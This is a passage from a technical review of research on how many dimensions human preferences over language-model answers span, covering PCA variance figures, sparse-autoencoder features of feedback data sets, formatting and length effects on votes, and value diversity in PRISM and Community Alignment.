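| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% | 0.835 |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% | 0.902 |
| Language-model answers | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% | 0.540 |

Language-model answers have the worst result on every measure. Almost 94% of their variance lies outside the fifteen named directions. The directions also overlap, and on average, any fourteen of them predict 46% of the variance in the remaining one. This may be because some have similar meanings, such as "practicality" and "actionability", or "conciseness" and "efficiency".

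### The best that PCA could do

Dividing the coverage by the ratio gives the share of variance that the leading principal components capture. For moral dilemmas, 15.1% divided by 57.8% is about 26%. The same calculation gives about 31% for films, 32% for wines and 43% for language-model answers. By these figures, the first ten or fifteen components capture less than half of the variance in every case.

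Wojtowicz and colleagues also conclude that no set of 10 or 15 directions captures a majority of the variance, whether a language model or PCA supplied the directions. Their appendix contains a scree plot for each of the four collections, which graphs the components' shares of variance in descending order. All four curves decline slowly and smoothly, with no sharp elbow. If a few strong dimensions stood out from background noise, the curves would fall steeply and then flatten at an elbow.

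Figures in the appendix also give an estimate of where each curve starts, which is the share of variance the first principal component captures. For the moral dilemmas, the named direction with the largest variance is privacy. It captures 2.23% of the total, which is 57.6% of what the first component captures, so the first component captures about 3.9%. The same calculation gives about 5% for films, 4% for wines and 9% for language-model answers.

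However, the 43% for language-model answers may be wrong. The appendix lists the variance of each named direction separately, and the fifteen figures for language-model answers add up to 11.1%, above the coverage of 6.2%. The sum is higher because the directions overlap, so it counts their shared variance more than once. The paper defines the ratio to PCA using perpendicular directions, which gives 43%. If the team's software used the simple sum instead, the first fifteen components capture 11.1% divided by 14.4%, or about 77%, of the variance.

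The listed numbers fit the second possibility well. The appendix gives a running ratio after each added direction, from which we can calculate each principal component's share. With the simple sums, those shares fall almost steadily from 8.6% to about 4%, as they should in a PCA spectrum. But 77% is a clear majority, which would contradict the paper's text. The two calculations nearly agree for dilemmas, films and wines, so it is safe to conclude that ten or fifteen directions capture less than half of the variance in those collections. Whether this is also true of language-model answers is unresolved.

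### Small collections

Even a correct figure for language-model answers would be hard to interpret, because the collection contains only 50 of them. After PCA subtracts the mean, 50 points span at most 49 dimensions, however many entries the embeddings have. If the data had no low-dimensional structure and all 49 components captured equal variance, fifteen of them would capture 31% of the total.

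| Options | Size of collection | Most components possible | Share held by 10 or 15 equal components | Leading components' share, from coverage | Leading components' share, from simple sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 300 | 299 | 3% | 26% | 28% |
| Films | 100 | 99 | 10% | 31% | 33% |
| Wines | 100 | 99 | 15% | 32% | 33% |
| Language-model answers | 50 | 49 | 31% | 43% | 77% |

Variance is therefore most concentrated in the moral dilemmas relative to an even spread, although their leading components capture the smallest share in absolute terms. Their first ten components capture about eight times the variance they would if all components were equal. For language-model answers, 43% would be only 1.4 times the even share.

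PCA on a small sample also tends to overstate how much variance the leading components capture, because it fits accidental patterns along with real ones. With thousands of answers on the same subjects, the first fifteen components would probably capture a smaller share. Adding new subjects would probably lower it further.

The random pairing of options also matters. Luo and colleagues compare two answers to the same prompt, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues pair options from anywhere in the collection. If the 50 answers respond to different prompts, part of the variance comes from differences in subject, and users don't have to choose between, say, a recipe and a history lesson. Dimensions named "sustainability" and "historical context" suggest that the answers cover different subjects.

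### Variance without any choices

For three of the four collections, the spectra are evidence against the claim that answers vary along few directions. They cannot show how many directions matter to people, because they describe only the answers and contain no information about preferences.

In the moral dilemmas, the direction named "moral integrity" ranks seventh of ten by variance, with 1.56%, behind privacy, informality and efficiency, even though the team asked participants which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. Among the directions for language-model answers, conciseness has only 0.45% of the variance. PCA might easily discard this direction, although it would matter most to someone who cares mainly about brevity.

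Jolliffe describes an extreme case from meteorology. Airport forecasters need to predict the height of the cloud base, which depends on humidity near the ground. The difference between the air temperature and the dew point measures this humidity. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, the last principal component was approximately this difference. It accounted for 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

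Text embeddings have a similar weakness. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, argue that embeddings mix a text's stance and values with its style and wording. The two kinds of information tend to occur together, so distances between embeddings can appear to track preferences, but they mislead when that correlation breaks. Blair and colleagues created synthetic training data that broke the correlation, which significantly improved preference prediction on 11 data sets from online deliberations.

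### Predicting twenty choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their named directions in two pre-registered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices. In the film study, participants picked the film they would rather watch at that moment.

About a third of the participants, 153 in one study and 152 in the other, only made choices in the main task. For each of them, the team fitted two models with ten weights each. One model used the ten named directions, and the other used ten random, mutually perpendicular directions. The team fitted each model to 19 of a person's choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every choice.

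The named directions correctly predicted 8.1 percentage points more of the choices on dilemmas and 6.8 points more on films, or between one and two more choices per person out of 20. For these results, the team used cross-validation on other participants to choose how strongly to penalize large weights. With the penalty it had fixed before collecting the data, the gains were 7.3 and 4.6 points. The film gain depends noticeably on this setting, but both gains remain statistically significant.

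The team repeated the predictions with the first ten principal components, pooling all participants. The named directions predicted better than the principal components on dilemmas and about as well on films, and both did better than random directions. On films, the principal components capture about twice as much variance as the named directions, but this did not visibly improve accuracy. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result because the comparison was not pre-registered and the paper presents it only as a graph.

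### How a minority of the variance can be enough

Twenty choices are far too few to estimate 4,096 weights. Many different sets of weights fit all twenty choices perfectly but give different predictions for the next pair. Restricting the model to ten directions removes most of these possibilities. The restriction helps if the discarded directions mostly contain differences the person ignores, regardless of how much variance those directions capture.

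Suppose that options differ in 100 independent features with equal variance, and that a person always chooses by one of them. A researcher averages the difference vectors of 20 choices and uses the result as a reward head. The feature the person cares about has a clearly positive average. The other 99 have small averages that differ from zero by chance, but together these errors outweigh the signal. If the features are normally distributed, the head correctly predicts about 61% of new choices.

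If the researcher keeps only ten features, including the right one, they hold 10% of the variance, but accuracy rises to about 78% because 90 sources of error are gone. If the ten don't include the right one, accuracy falls to 50%, although they hold the same share of the variance. Accuracy depends on how much of the person's score the retained directions determine.

In this example, ten random directions give an accuracy of about 53%, lower than the 61% without any restriction. Each direction is a mixture of all 100 features, so the ten together retain only a little of the one that matters. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe their gain over random directions as an improvement over ordinary preference learning, but ordinary preference learning would fit all 4,096 weights with a penalty, and they do not report such a fit. The gain over it could well be smaller than the 8.1 and 6.8 points gained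 over random directions.

The team also simulated people whose preferences lay entirely within the ten named directions. Each cared strongly about two or three of them and made somewhat noisy choices. After 20 choices, the model with the named directions predicted 58.7% of the choices on dilemmas and 64.7% on films, compared with 52.2% and 55.1% for random directions. Accuracy was modest even though no relevant direction was missing. A low score for a real person could therefore come from noise and the small number of choices, and would not by itself show that the person's tastes have more than ten dimensions.

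### Weak points of the experiments

All participants, including those who only made choices, began with five practice rounds that each showed one of the named dimensions and asked which option had more of it. This may have encouraged people to judge later options by those dimensions, which would favour the named directions over random ones. The problem is worse in the comparison with PCA, where about two thirds of the pooled participants also saw named dimensions after every choice in the main task.

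The team drew the random directions once and used them for everybody in a study. The reported p-values account for variation between participants but not between draws. Repeating the analysis with many sets of random directions would need no new participants.

The experiments also do not separate shared tastes from individual ones. The team fitted each model to one person's choices alone and did not compare it with a population direction. If nearly everyone approves of the same actions, different people's ten weights could be almost identical, and the named directions would still predict choices better than random ones. The results support the claim that ten well-chosen directions help predict a person's choices from little data, but they do not show how many directions people differ along.

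### Corrections in words

Because the directions have names, people can correct the model's inferences about them. The other two thirds of the participants did this after each choice. A panel showed three inferences, for example that the person values tradition. One group could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change its level on a five-step scale. The team then adjusted the fitted weights towards these answers.

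On dilemmas, this raised accuracy above that of the named directions alone, by 4.5 points for keeping or removing and by 2.3 points for changing levels. On films, changing levels added 2.6 points, while keeping or removing made no reliable difference (an estimated −0.7 points). People in that last group still preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections, so people's agreement with a list of named preferences is not evidence that the list predicts their choices.

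Wojtowicz and colleagues did not run either kind of test on language-model answers. The gains on films and dilemmas may not extend to these answers, because their fifteen directions overlap much more and cover a smaller share of the variance. Low coverage alone would not rule out good predictions, as the film results show. A test would need each person to judge a series of answer pairs, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt.

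## Readable features that predict choices in feedback data sets

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Rajiv Movva, Smitha Milli, Sewon Min and Emma Pierson, ICLR 2026) starts from comparisons that people have already made, whereas in *From Weights to Words* a language model proposed the dimensions of preference before anyone had made a choice. The method finds recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, gives each difference a short name, and measures which of them predict the choices.

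On average, 32 readable features per data set recover 67% of the signal in human feedback that a black-box reward model can predict. But the share ranges from 30% to 93% across data sets, and some features make an answer more likely to be chosen in one data set and less likely in another.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds differences

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In a sparse autoencoder, most entries of the code are zero for any one input, so the code represents each input with only a few features. Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder for each data set, in five steps.

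1. Embed both answers without the prompt and subtract one embedding from the other, which gives 1,536 numbers. The order of the answers is random, so this difference contains no information about which answer the person chose.
2. Compute 32 weighted sums of these numbers, one for each feature. This part of the network is the encoder.
3. Keep the largest sums, about four per pair on average, and set the others to zero. A pair that differs in many ways can keep more than four.
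4. Multiply each remaining number by that feature's own direction in embedding space and add up the results. This part is the decoder.
5. Adjust the encoder and the decoder until the rebuilt differences are as close as possible to the real ones.

Many sparse autoencoders allow only positive feature values, but Movva and colleagues also allow negative ones. A positive value for "uses emojis" means that answer A uses more of them, and a negative value means that answer B does. With positive values only, the network tended to learn the same quality twice, once for each answer. The training also rewards the network for rebuilding the differences from its first eight features alone, which encourages a mixture of broad and specific features.

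Movva and colleagues used 32 features but also tried 16, 64 and 128. Using more than 32 did not improve the prediction of choices, but it did produce more readable differences. On Community Alignment, a data set with participants from five countries, increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct, reliably named ones from 24 to 72. The answers therefore differ in many more ways that can be named than are needed to predict choices.

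### Naming and checking the features

To name a feature, the team shows GPT-5 five pairs with very high values and asks what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and judges which answer in each pair fits the name better. The correlation between these judgements and the feature's values measures how well the name fits. The team generates five candidate names, keeps the one with the highest correlation, and discards the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

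This test is lenient because, with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average correlation over all features is 0.33, so a typical name describes only part of what makes its feature active. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise looking at the underlying pairs.

Some Community Alignment annotators had written explanations of why they preferred an answer, which were not given to the method. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 47 predictive features, and by majority they found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

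The main alternative, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), does not use embeddings. It prompts a language model with individual pairs to propose principles, then clusters and tests them. Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from each method on five data sets. After controlling for length, 43 of their own 50 features predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set about harmful requests. When one regression on that data set included both lists, eight principles and four sparse features remained significant.

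### Sparse features and principal components

PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular, but the directions of real qualities may not be. Suppose half of all pairs differ only in formatting and the other half only in whether an answer refuses, by equal amounts, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart in embedding space. The first principal component then lies midway between formatting and refusal and accounts for 75% of the variance. The second contrasts them and accounts for the other 25%. Neither corresponds to a quality that a person would name. A sparse autoencoder limited to one feature per pair can reconstruct every difference exactly, but only if its features are formatting and refusal.

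Most sparse autoencoders have more features than their input has dimensions, so their features cannot all be perpendicular, as O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024) note in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. With 32 features in 1,536 dimensions, the features could all be perpendicular, but the training described above does not require this.

To test the effect on naming, Movva and colleagues replaced the sparse features with either the first 32 principal components or the 32 embedding entries that vary most. The table gives averages over the seven data sets.

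| Directions | Correlation between name and values | Reliably named, of 32 | Reliably named and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Embedding entries with the most variance | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

Principal components came last, behind even the raw entries of the embedding. This is a reason for caution in reading meaning into the components found by Luo and colleagues, who left them mostly unexamined. However, the test favours sparse features. It only uses pairs in which a feature is not zero, and a sparse autoencoder has already set the small, ambiguous values to zero. A principal component is almost never exactly zero, so the judge also had to rate pairs that barely differ along it. Restricting the test to pairs with large values would be fairer to PCA. The comparison also covers only the features' names, so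 it does not show that principal components predict choices less well.

PCA has the advantage that the same table always gives the same components, apart from their signs, unless two have exactly equal variance. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights and can end up with different features each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the internal activity of language models, with only the random starting weights differing within each pair. With about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close counterpart in the other run. With about 33,000 features on a much smaller model, 42% did.

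Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller autoencoders, so one with 32 features may be much more stable. Movva and colleagues repeated their training on HH-RLHF with a second random start and say that a randomly chosen feature generally has a very similar counterpart. They support this with five example pairs of features, matched by how similar the features' descriptions are, whereas Paulo and Belrose required a one-to-one match between the directions themselves. Many HH-RLHF features concern refusals or clarifying questions, so two different directions could easily receive similar descriptions.

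### How much of the signal the features recover

Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression to predict choices from the features. They compare it with a reward model, Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned on the choices. They evaluate both by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which answer A won than to a random pair in which answer B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The share in the last column is the sparse features' improvement over 0.5 divided by the reward model's.

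| Data set | Reliably named features | Of these, predict choices | AUC of reward model | AUC of sparse features | Share of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | 22 | 7 | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit (comments ranked by upvotes) | 25 | 12 | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
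| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Tulu 3 (a training mixture for open models) | 19 | 15 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The abstract mentions seven data sets, but the 67% is the average of the five shares in the table. The features recover more than half of the signal in four of those five. As the paper describes it, the regression uses all 32 features, including those that failed the naming test, so the named features alone may recover less. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier workshop paper on the same approach, reported that just 5 to 10 concepts captured much of the signal in six data sets.

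A high share does not mean that the features predict choices well. They have a higher AUC on Reddit than on LMArena but a much lower share, because the reward model predicts choices better on Reddit. Even the reward model is far from perfect on LMArena, presumably in part because people's votes are noisy.

Most of the missing third is already lost in a regression on all 1,536 numbers of the embedding difference, which recovers 77% of the reward model's signal on average. The sparse features recover 84% of the embeddings' signal. Both do worst on HH-RLHF, where the prompt matters more. Adding terms that combine prompt and answer raised the embeddings' AUC on that data set from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's.

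The results also apply only to some choices. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. They also left out many close comparisons, since for PRISM they predicted only choices between the best-rated and worst-rated answers, and for Reddit only pairs in which one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other.

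Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that such features are learned separately from the reward and may not be relevant to preferences. The counts in the table support this for LMArena, where 15 of the 22 named features do not reliably predict votes. The counts also depend on sample size, and nearly every feature reliably predicts choices in Community Alignment, the largest data set.

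### Length and formatting

Direct answers and structured formatting are the two qualities that most consistently predict choices across the data sets. On LMArena, responses differ in their use of headings, lists and bold text in 45% of pairs, and using them raises the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. On Community Alignment, using prose instead of a list lowers it by 48 points. Both effects are estimated with a control for the difference in word count. When Movva and colleagues drop that control, features resembling length appear among the predictors.

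Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured presentation directly in 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, a government-run site where users compare two anonymous models. Their regression includes a rating for each language model, so the estimates for formatting don't reflect the general strength of models that format heavily. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning when formatting was the only aspect of presentation included, and 11.0% higher odds after they added length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The corresponding increases were 8.3% for length and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary. Raising the odds by 11% would change a 50% chance of winning to about 53%.

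These features often appear together. Adding the other formatting features to the regression reduced the estimates for headings and lists by about 60% each, since long answers tend to contain all of them. Longer answers may also be more complete, so the effect of length is not necessarily a bias.

The regression with model ratings and formatting classified 63.5% of the votes correctly. Adding length raised this to 63.7%, and adding the language features raised it to 64.2%. The team fitted and tested the regression on the same votes, so accuracy on new votes could be lower. The 63.5% also reflects the model ratings, so the contribution of formatting alone is unknown. Presentation can still decide close contests, and 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking after the full adjustment. The adjusted ranking did not clearly agree better with outside tests of capability than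 the original. LMArena, now called Arena.ai, has adjusted its default leaderboard for length, headings, lists and bold text since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

Length was also the strongest of twelve features measured in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which compared answers to the same prompt in PRISM. One standard deviation of extra length went with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings. A person's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation typically differed by 52 points, so most of the variation in ratings has other sources.

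### The same feature with opposite signs

Because each data set has its own autoencoder, features from different data sets are not directly comparable. Movva and colleagues therefore chose twelve general descriptions and had a language model judge which answer fitted each one better, using 10,000 pairs from each data set. They then estimated the effect of fitting each description better on an answer's win rate, again controlling for length.

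Several features had opposite effects in different data sets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of all twelve features. A critical stance that emphasises harms helped on Reddit and hurt on Community Alignment. These reversals generally separated Reddit and LMArena from the other three data sets. The team picked the descriptions because they seemed interesting, so the results show that reversals occur but not how common they are.

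The effect of refusing a request reverses between data sets, which has more serious consequences. On LMArena, refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that data set. On HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request lowers it by 34.

The same components could still describe answers in every data set, but their weights would have to differ between data sets, at least for these features. If a developer pools the data sets, opposite preferences about jokes partly cancel, as the helpfulness and harmlessness choices within HH-RLHF do.

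The data sets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so the reversals do not show that different people want different things. In Community Alignment, for example, mentioning sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The rejected answers bring up sustainability when someone asks for advice on formal clothes or building a website. Annotators probably objected to the irrelevance, so a reward model that learned to penalize sustainability in general would misrepresent their preferences.

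### Relabelling harmful choices

When LMArena users vote against refusals, the winning answer often contains toxic or sexual content. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature, so that the refusal counted as the better answer. They then trained reward models on the original and the altered data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25% of the safety questions right.

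The reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions. It had learned to score refusals below harmful answers, which is worse than ignoring safety. After 1,000 swaps, the safety score was 46.2%, and accuracy on the other parts of the test stayed within the original model's margin of error. So a single feature was enough to find votes with a large effect on safety, although the repaired model still failed more than half of the safety questions. Comparing this method with a simpler rule, such as swapping pairs in which a language model detects a refusal, would help show how much the sparse autoencoder contributes.

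The same 1,000 swaps also changed the chatbot rankings. Of 30 models, 16 gained or lost at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team decided that these votes should not count, which is a judgement about what the data are for. The features make such a decision visible but do not identify which preferences are harmful.

### Weights for individual annotators

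Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's weight varies between people. The weight for prose over lists varied most, with an average of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The next most variable feature had a standard deviation of 0.22, and the least variable had about 0.07. They estimated that 18% of annotators prefer prose, although the population as a whole strongly prefers lists. They also split the annotators randomly into two halves and ranked the features by disagreement within each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

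They then fitted a general model to the less active annotators and, for each of the others, personalized only the weight for this feature. With 16 conversations per person, the AUC on new conversations rose by up to 1.1%. With fewer conversations, choosing pairs that differed strongly in format helped. A developer could use this method to adapt the layout of answers to each person while keeping, for example, political content the same for everyone.

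The gain is statistically reliable but small, and it comes from the feature on which people disagree most. Chen and colleagues also found that people in PRISM who asked in written comments for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. Yet personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable gain from individual terms on either data set.

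## How the choice of answers shown limits the differences that data can reveal

People can only express preferences about differences between the answers they see. If every answer is secular, their choices don't show who would have preferred a religious one. The small gains from personal weights in PRISM and Community Alignment could therefore mean that people want much the same things, or that the answers they saw were too similar to reveal where they disagree.

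### Two data sets that record who made each choice

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first completed a survey about their background and values. The team then asked each of them to have six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about something connected with their values, and two about something controversial in their community.

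Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation and gave two answers at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues report that these pairs were more alike in style and content than the opening answers and received closer ratings. Later turns therefore add comparisons to the data set but less variation.

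Participants disagreed about the models. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in subject, because people wrote their own prompts and two participants almost never judged the same answers. But ratings also differed between people within clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

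The Community Alignment data set comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a project led by researchers at Meta. For the paper, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The released data set contains the choices of a separate group of 3,603 paid annotators in the same countries.

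| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | none | 2,582 |
| Source of the answers | 21 models, each answering independently | One model, mostly writing several different answers at once |

A comparison here is one person's judgment of one set of two to four answers. Neither data set represents the world's population. PRISM participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment annotators needed some English even to judge answers in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English.

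### When answers vary along one direction only

Suppose that answers can differ in detail and in religious content, and that four people weight these qualities as follows. The numbers are invented. The last two columns show how much higher each person scores an answer that has one more unit of only one quality.

| Person | Weight on detail | Weight on religious content | Lead if only detail differs | Lead if only religious content differs |
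|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Carla | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| David | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If all pairs differ only in detail, Ana and Ben each choose the more detailed answer 88% of the time, and Carla and David each choose it 12% of the time. One weight per person, on detail, fits all these choices. The weight on religious content could take any value without changing the fit, and a PCA of the difference vectors would assign 100% of the variance to detail. The data look one-dimensional although the people differ along two dimensions. Pairs that differ in religious content would quickly separate Ana from Ben.

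The same limit applies to any number of qualities. A table of score differences, with one row per person and one column per pair, is the product of a table of weights and a table of difference vectors, so its rank cannot exceed the rank of either. A low rank is therefore only a lower bound on the number of dimensions along which people differ, unless the answers vary along many more dimensions than that rank.

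Real answers are seldom identical in any quality, but a small difference reveals almost as little about people's tastes as no difference. If the religious content of two otherwise equal answers differs by 0.1 units, Ana prefers the more religious one with a probability of 55% and Ben with a probability of 45%. After 100 such pairs, the observed share of more religious choices has a standard error of about five percentage points for each person, half the ten-point gap between them. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. LoRe, which its developers tested on PRISM, can therefore miss a real dimension of taste if the answers shown differ little along it.

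### The two axes of the World Values Survey

To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues used two dimensions along which people were already known to differ. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these dimensions from the World Values Survey, which has collected answers in almost 100 countries since 1981.

- Traditional versus secular-rational values. The traditional end emphasises religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. The secular-rational end emphasises reason and acceptance of social change.
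- Survival versus self-expression values. The survival end emphasises economic and physical security and goes with low trust in outsiders. The self-expression end emphasises individual autonomy, tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

Inglehart and Welzel obtained the axes by factor analysis, a relative of PCA that treats each survey answer as a weighted sum of a few shared factors plus a remainder specific to that question. They applied it to ten indicators, including the importance of God in a person's life, national pride, and whether abortion is justifiable. Two factors explained more than 70% of the variance between countries.

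The two factors explain less than half of the variance between individual respondents. Averaging over a country removes most of the variation among its people, and that variation need not follow the same directions as the differences between countries. Two axes can therefore describe countries well but individuals poorly. Suppose that differences between countries make up a quarter of all variance, and that two directions account for 70% of this quarter. If the other three quarters are spread evenly over ten directions, including these two, the two directions account for 20% of that part and 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 32.5% of the total.

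The number of axes also depends on the questions. Geert Hofstede found four dimensions in a worldwide survey of IBM employees, and Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values began with ten values and later expanded to 19. Comparing national averages on the Inglehart–Welzel axes assumes that the survey questions mean the same thing in every country, which critics dispute.

Zhang and colleagues agree that the two axes leave out much of human preference. Their argument depends only on people differing along these axes. If a data set cannot reveal these broad differences, it probably misses many narrower ones.

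### Placing people and models on the same axes

The YouGov survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for productivity tips. For 42 of them, the answers varied along one of the two axes. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, with four answers to each. Two answers represented opposite ends of an axis, one was balanced, and the fourth was what the model Llama 3.3 70B wrote without any instruction about values.

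Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5, and the traditional or survival answer 0. A person's position on an axis was their average score, excluding the times they chose the ordinary Llama answer. In every country, the positions had a single peak near "balanced" and spread into all four quadrants. The distributions for these everyday requests to a chatbot looked much alike across countries, although the same axes separate countries on questions about God and abortion.

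The team then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own words. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closer to one end of the axis than the balanced answer. Its judgments had matched the researchers' labels in 80–91% of test cases. In English, almost every model scored in the quadrant of secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model scores on both axes. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, but in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

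The comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models, because each person's position depends on few choices. If the 42 prompts divide evenly between the axes, each participant saw about seven per axis. Americans chose the ordinary Llama answer 61% of the time, which leaves about three scored choices per axis. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would have an expected position of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. A model's position is the average of about 21 answers per axis, so random answers would give a standard deviation of 0.09. People without any stable values would therefore appear almost three times as spread out as equally random models. Comparing each participant's positions on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the spread is stable.

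The popularity of the ordinary answer also complicates the 41% figure. Participants chose it 53% of the time in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance. When Zhang and colleagues included these choices, preferences shifted towards self-expression, although a sizeable group in each country remained on the survival side. So many people may be content with a typical model answer even if they fall outside the models' range on the axes.

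Random choices by participants cannot explain why the models all lean the same way. The team also measured the lean without the survey responses, by generating sets of four answers as a developer would when collecting preferences. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets contained at least one answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that leaned towards survival values. People shown a set without such answers could not have revealed a preference for the missing values.

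### Making the candidates differ on purpose

Developers usually get several candidate answers by running a model repeatedly with some randomness in its choice of words. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, did not consistently widen the range of values in the answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

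Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. To do this, they ask a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt then included an offer to talk through the task, a suggestion to work on it for just five minutes, and a defense of slowing down. Across models, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

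The team also tested whether training can recover preferences from such sets. They paired the opening prompts from PRISM with three kinds of candidates: independent answers from one Llama model, the original answers from PRISM's 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from one Llama model. A GPT-4o judge, instructed to prefer one of the four values, picked the best answer in each set, and the team trained models on those picks. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Each figure is the model's win rate against its original version, according to the same judge, so 50% means no change.

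| Value to be learned | Independent answers, one model | Original PRISM answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The judge applied the same value throughout, so disagreement between people cannot explain the weak results in the first two columns. When candidates were equally traditional, the procedure broke the tie arbitrarily, so the label contained no information about tradition. Using 21 models helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, but much less than asking one model for different answers.

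The gains did not extend to every combination of method and value. When Zhang and colleagues only showed the 8B model ten examples of preferred answers, its win rate for survival values was 42.8% with negatively correlated candidates and 49.4% with the original PRISM answers. They also acknowledge that they tested only these two axes, so the benefit for other kinds of preference is less certain.

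Community Alignment used Llama 3.3 70B to write three deliberately different answers and one ordinary answer to each opening prompt, and four different answers at each later turn. This gives annotators more to disagree about, but the variation then comes partly from the instruction to write different answers. The request for diverse values may explain why some answers about formal clothes or websites brought up sustainability, which annotators tended to reject. A PCA of these answers would count sustainability as a source of variation even if hardly any user would otherwise see it in answers on those topics. A preference data set can therefore have more dimensions than matter in ordinary use, as well as fewer.

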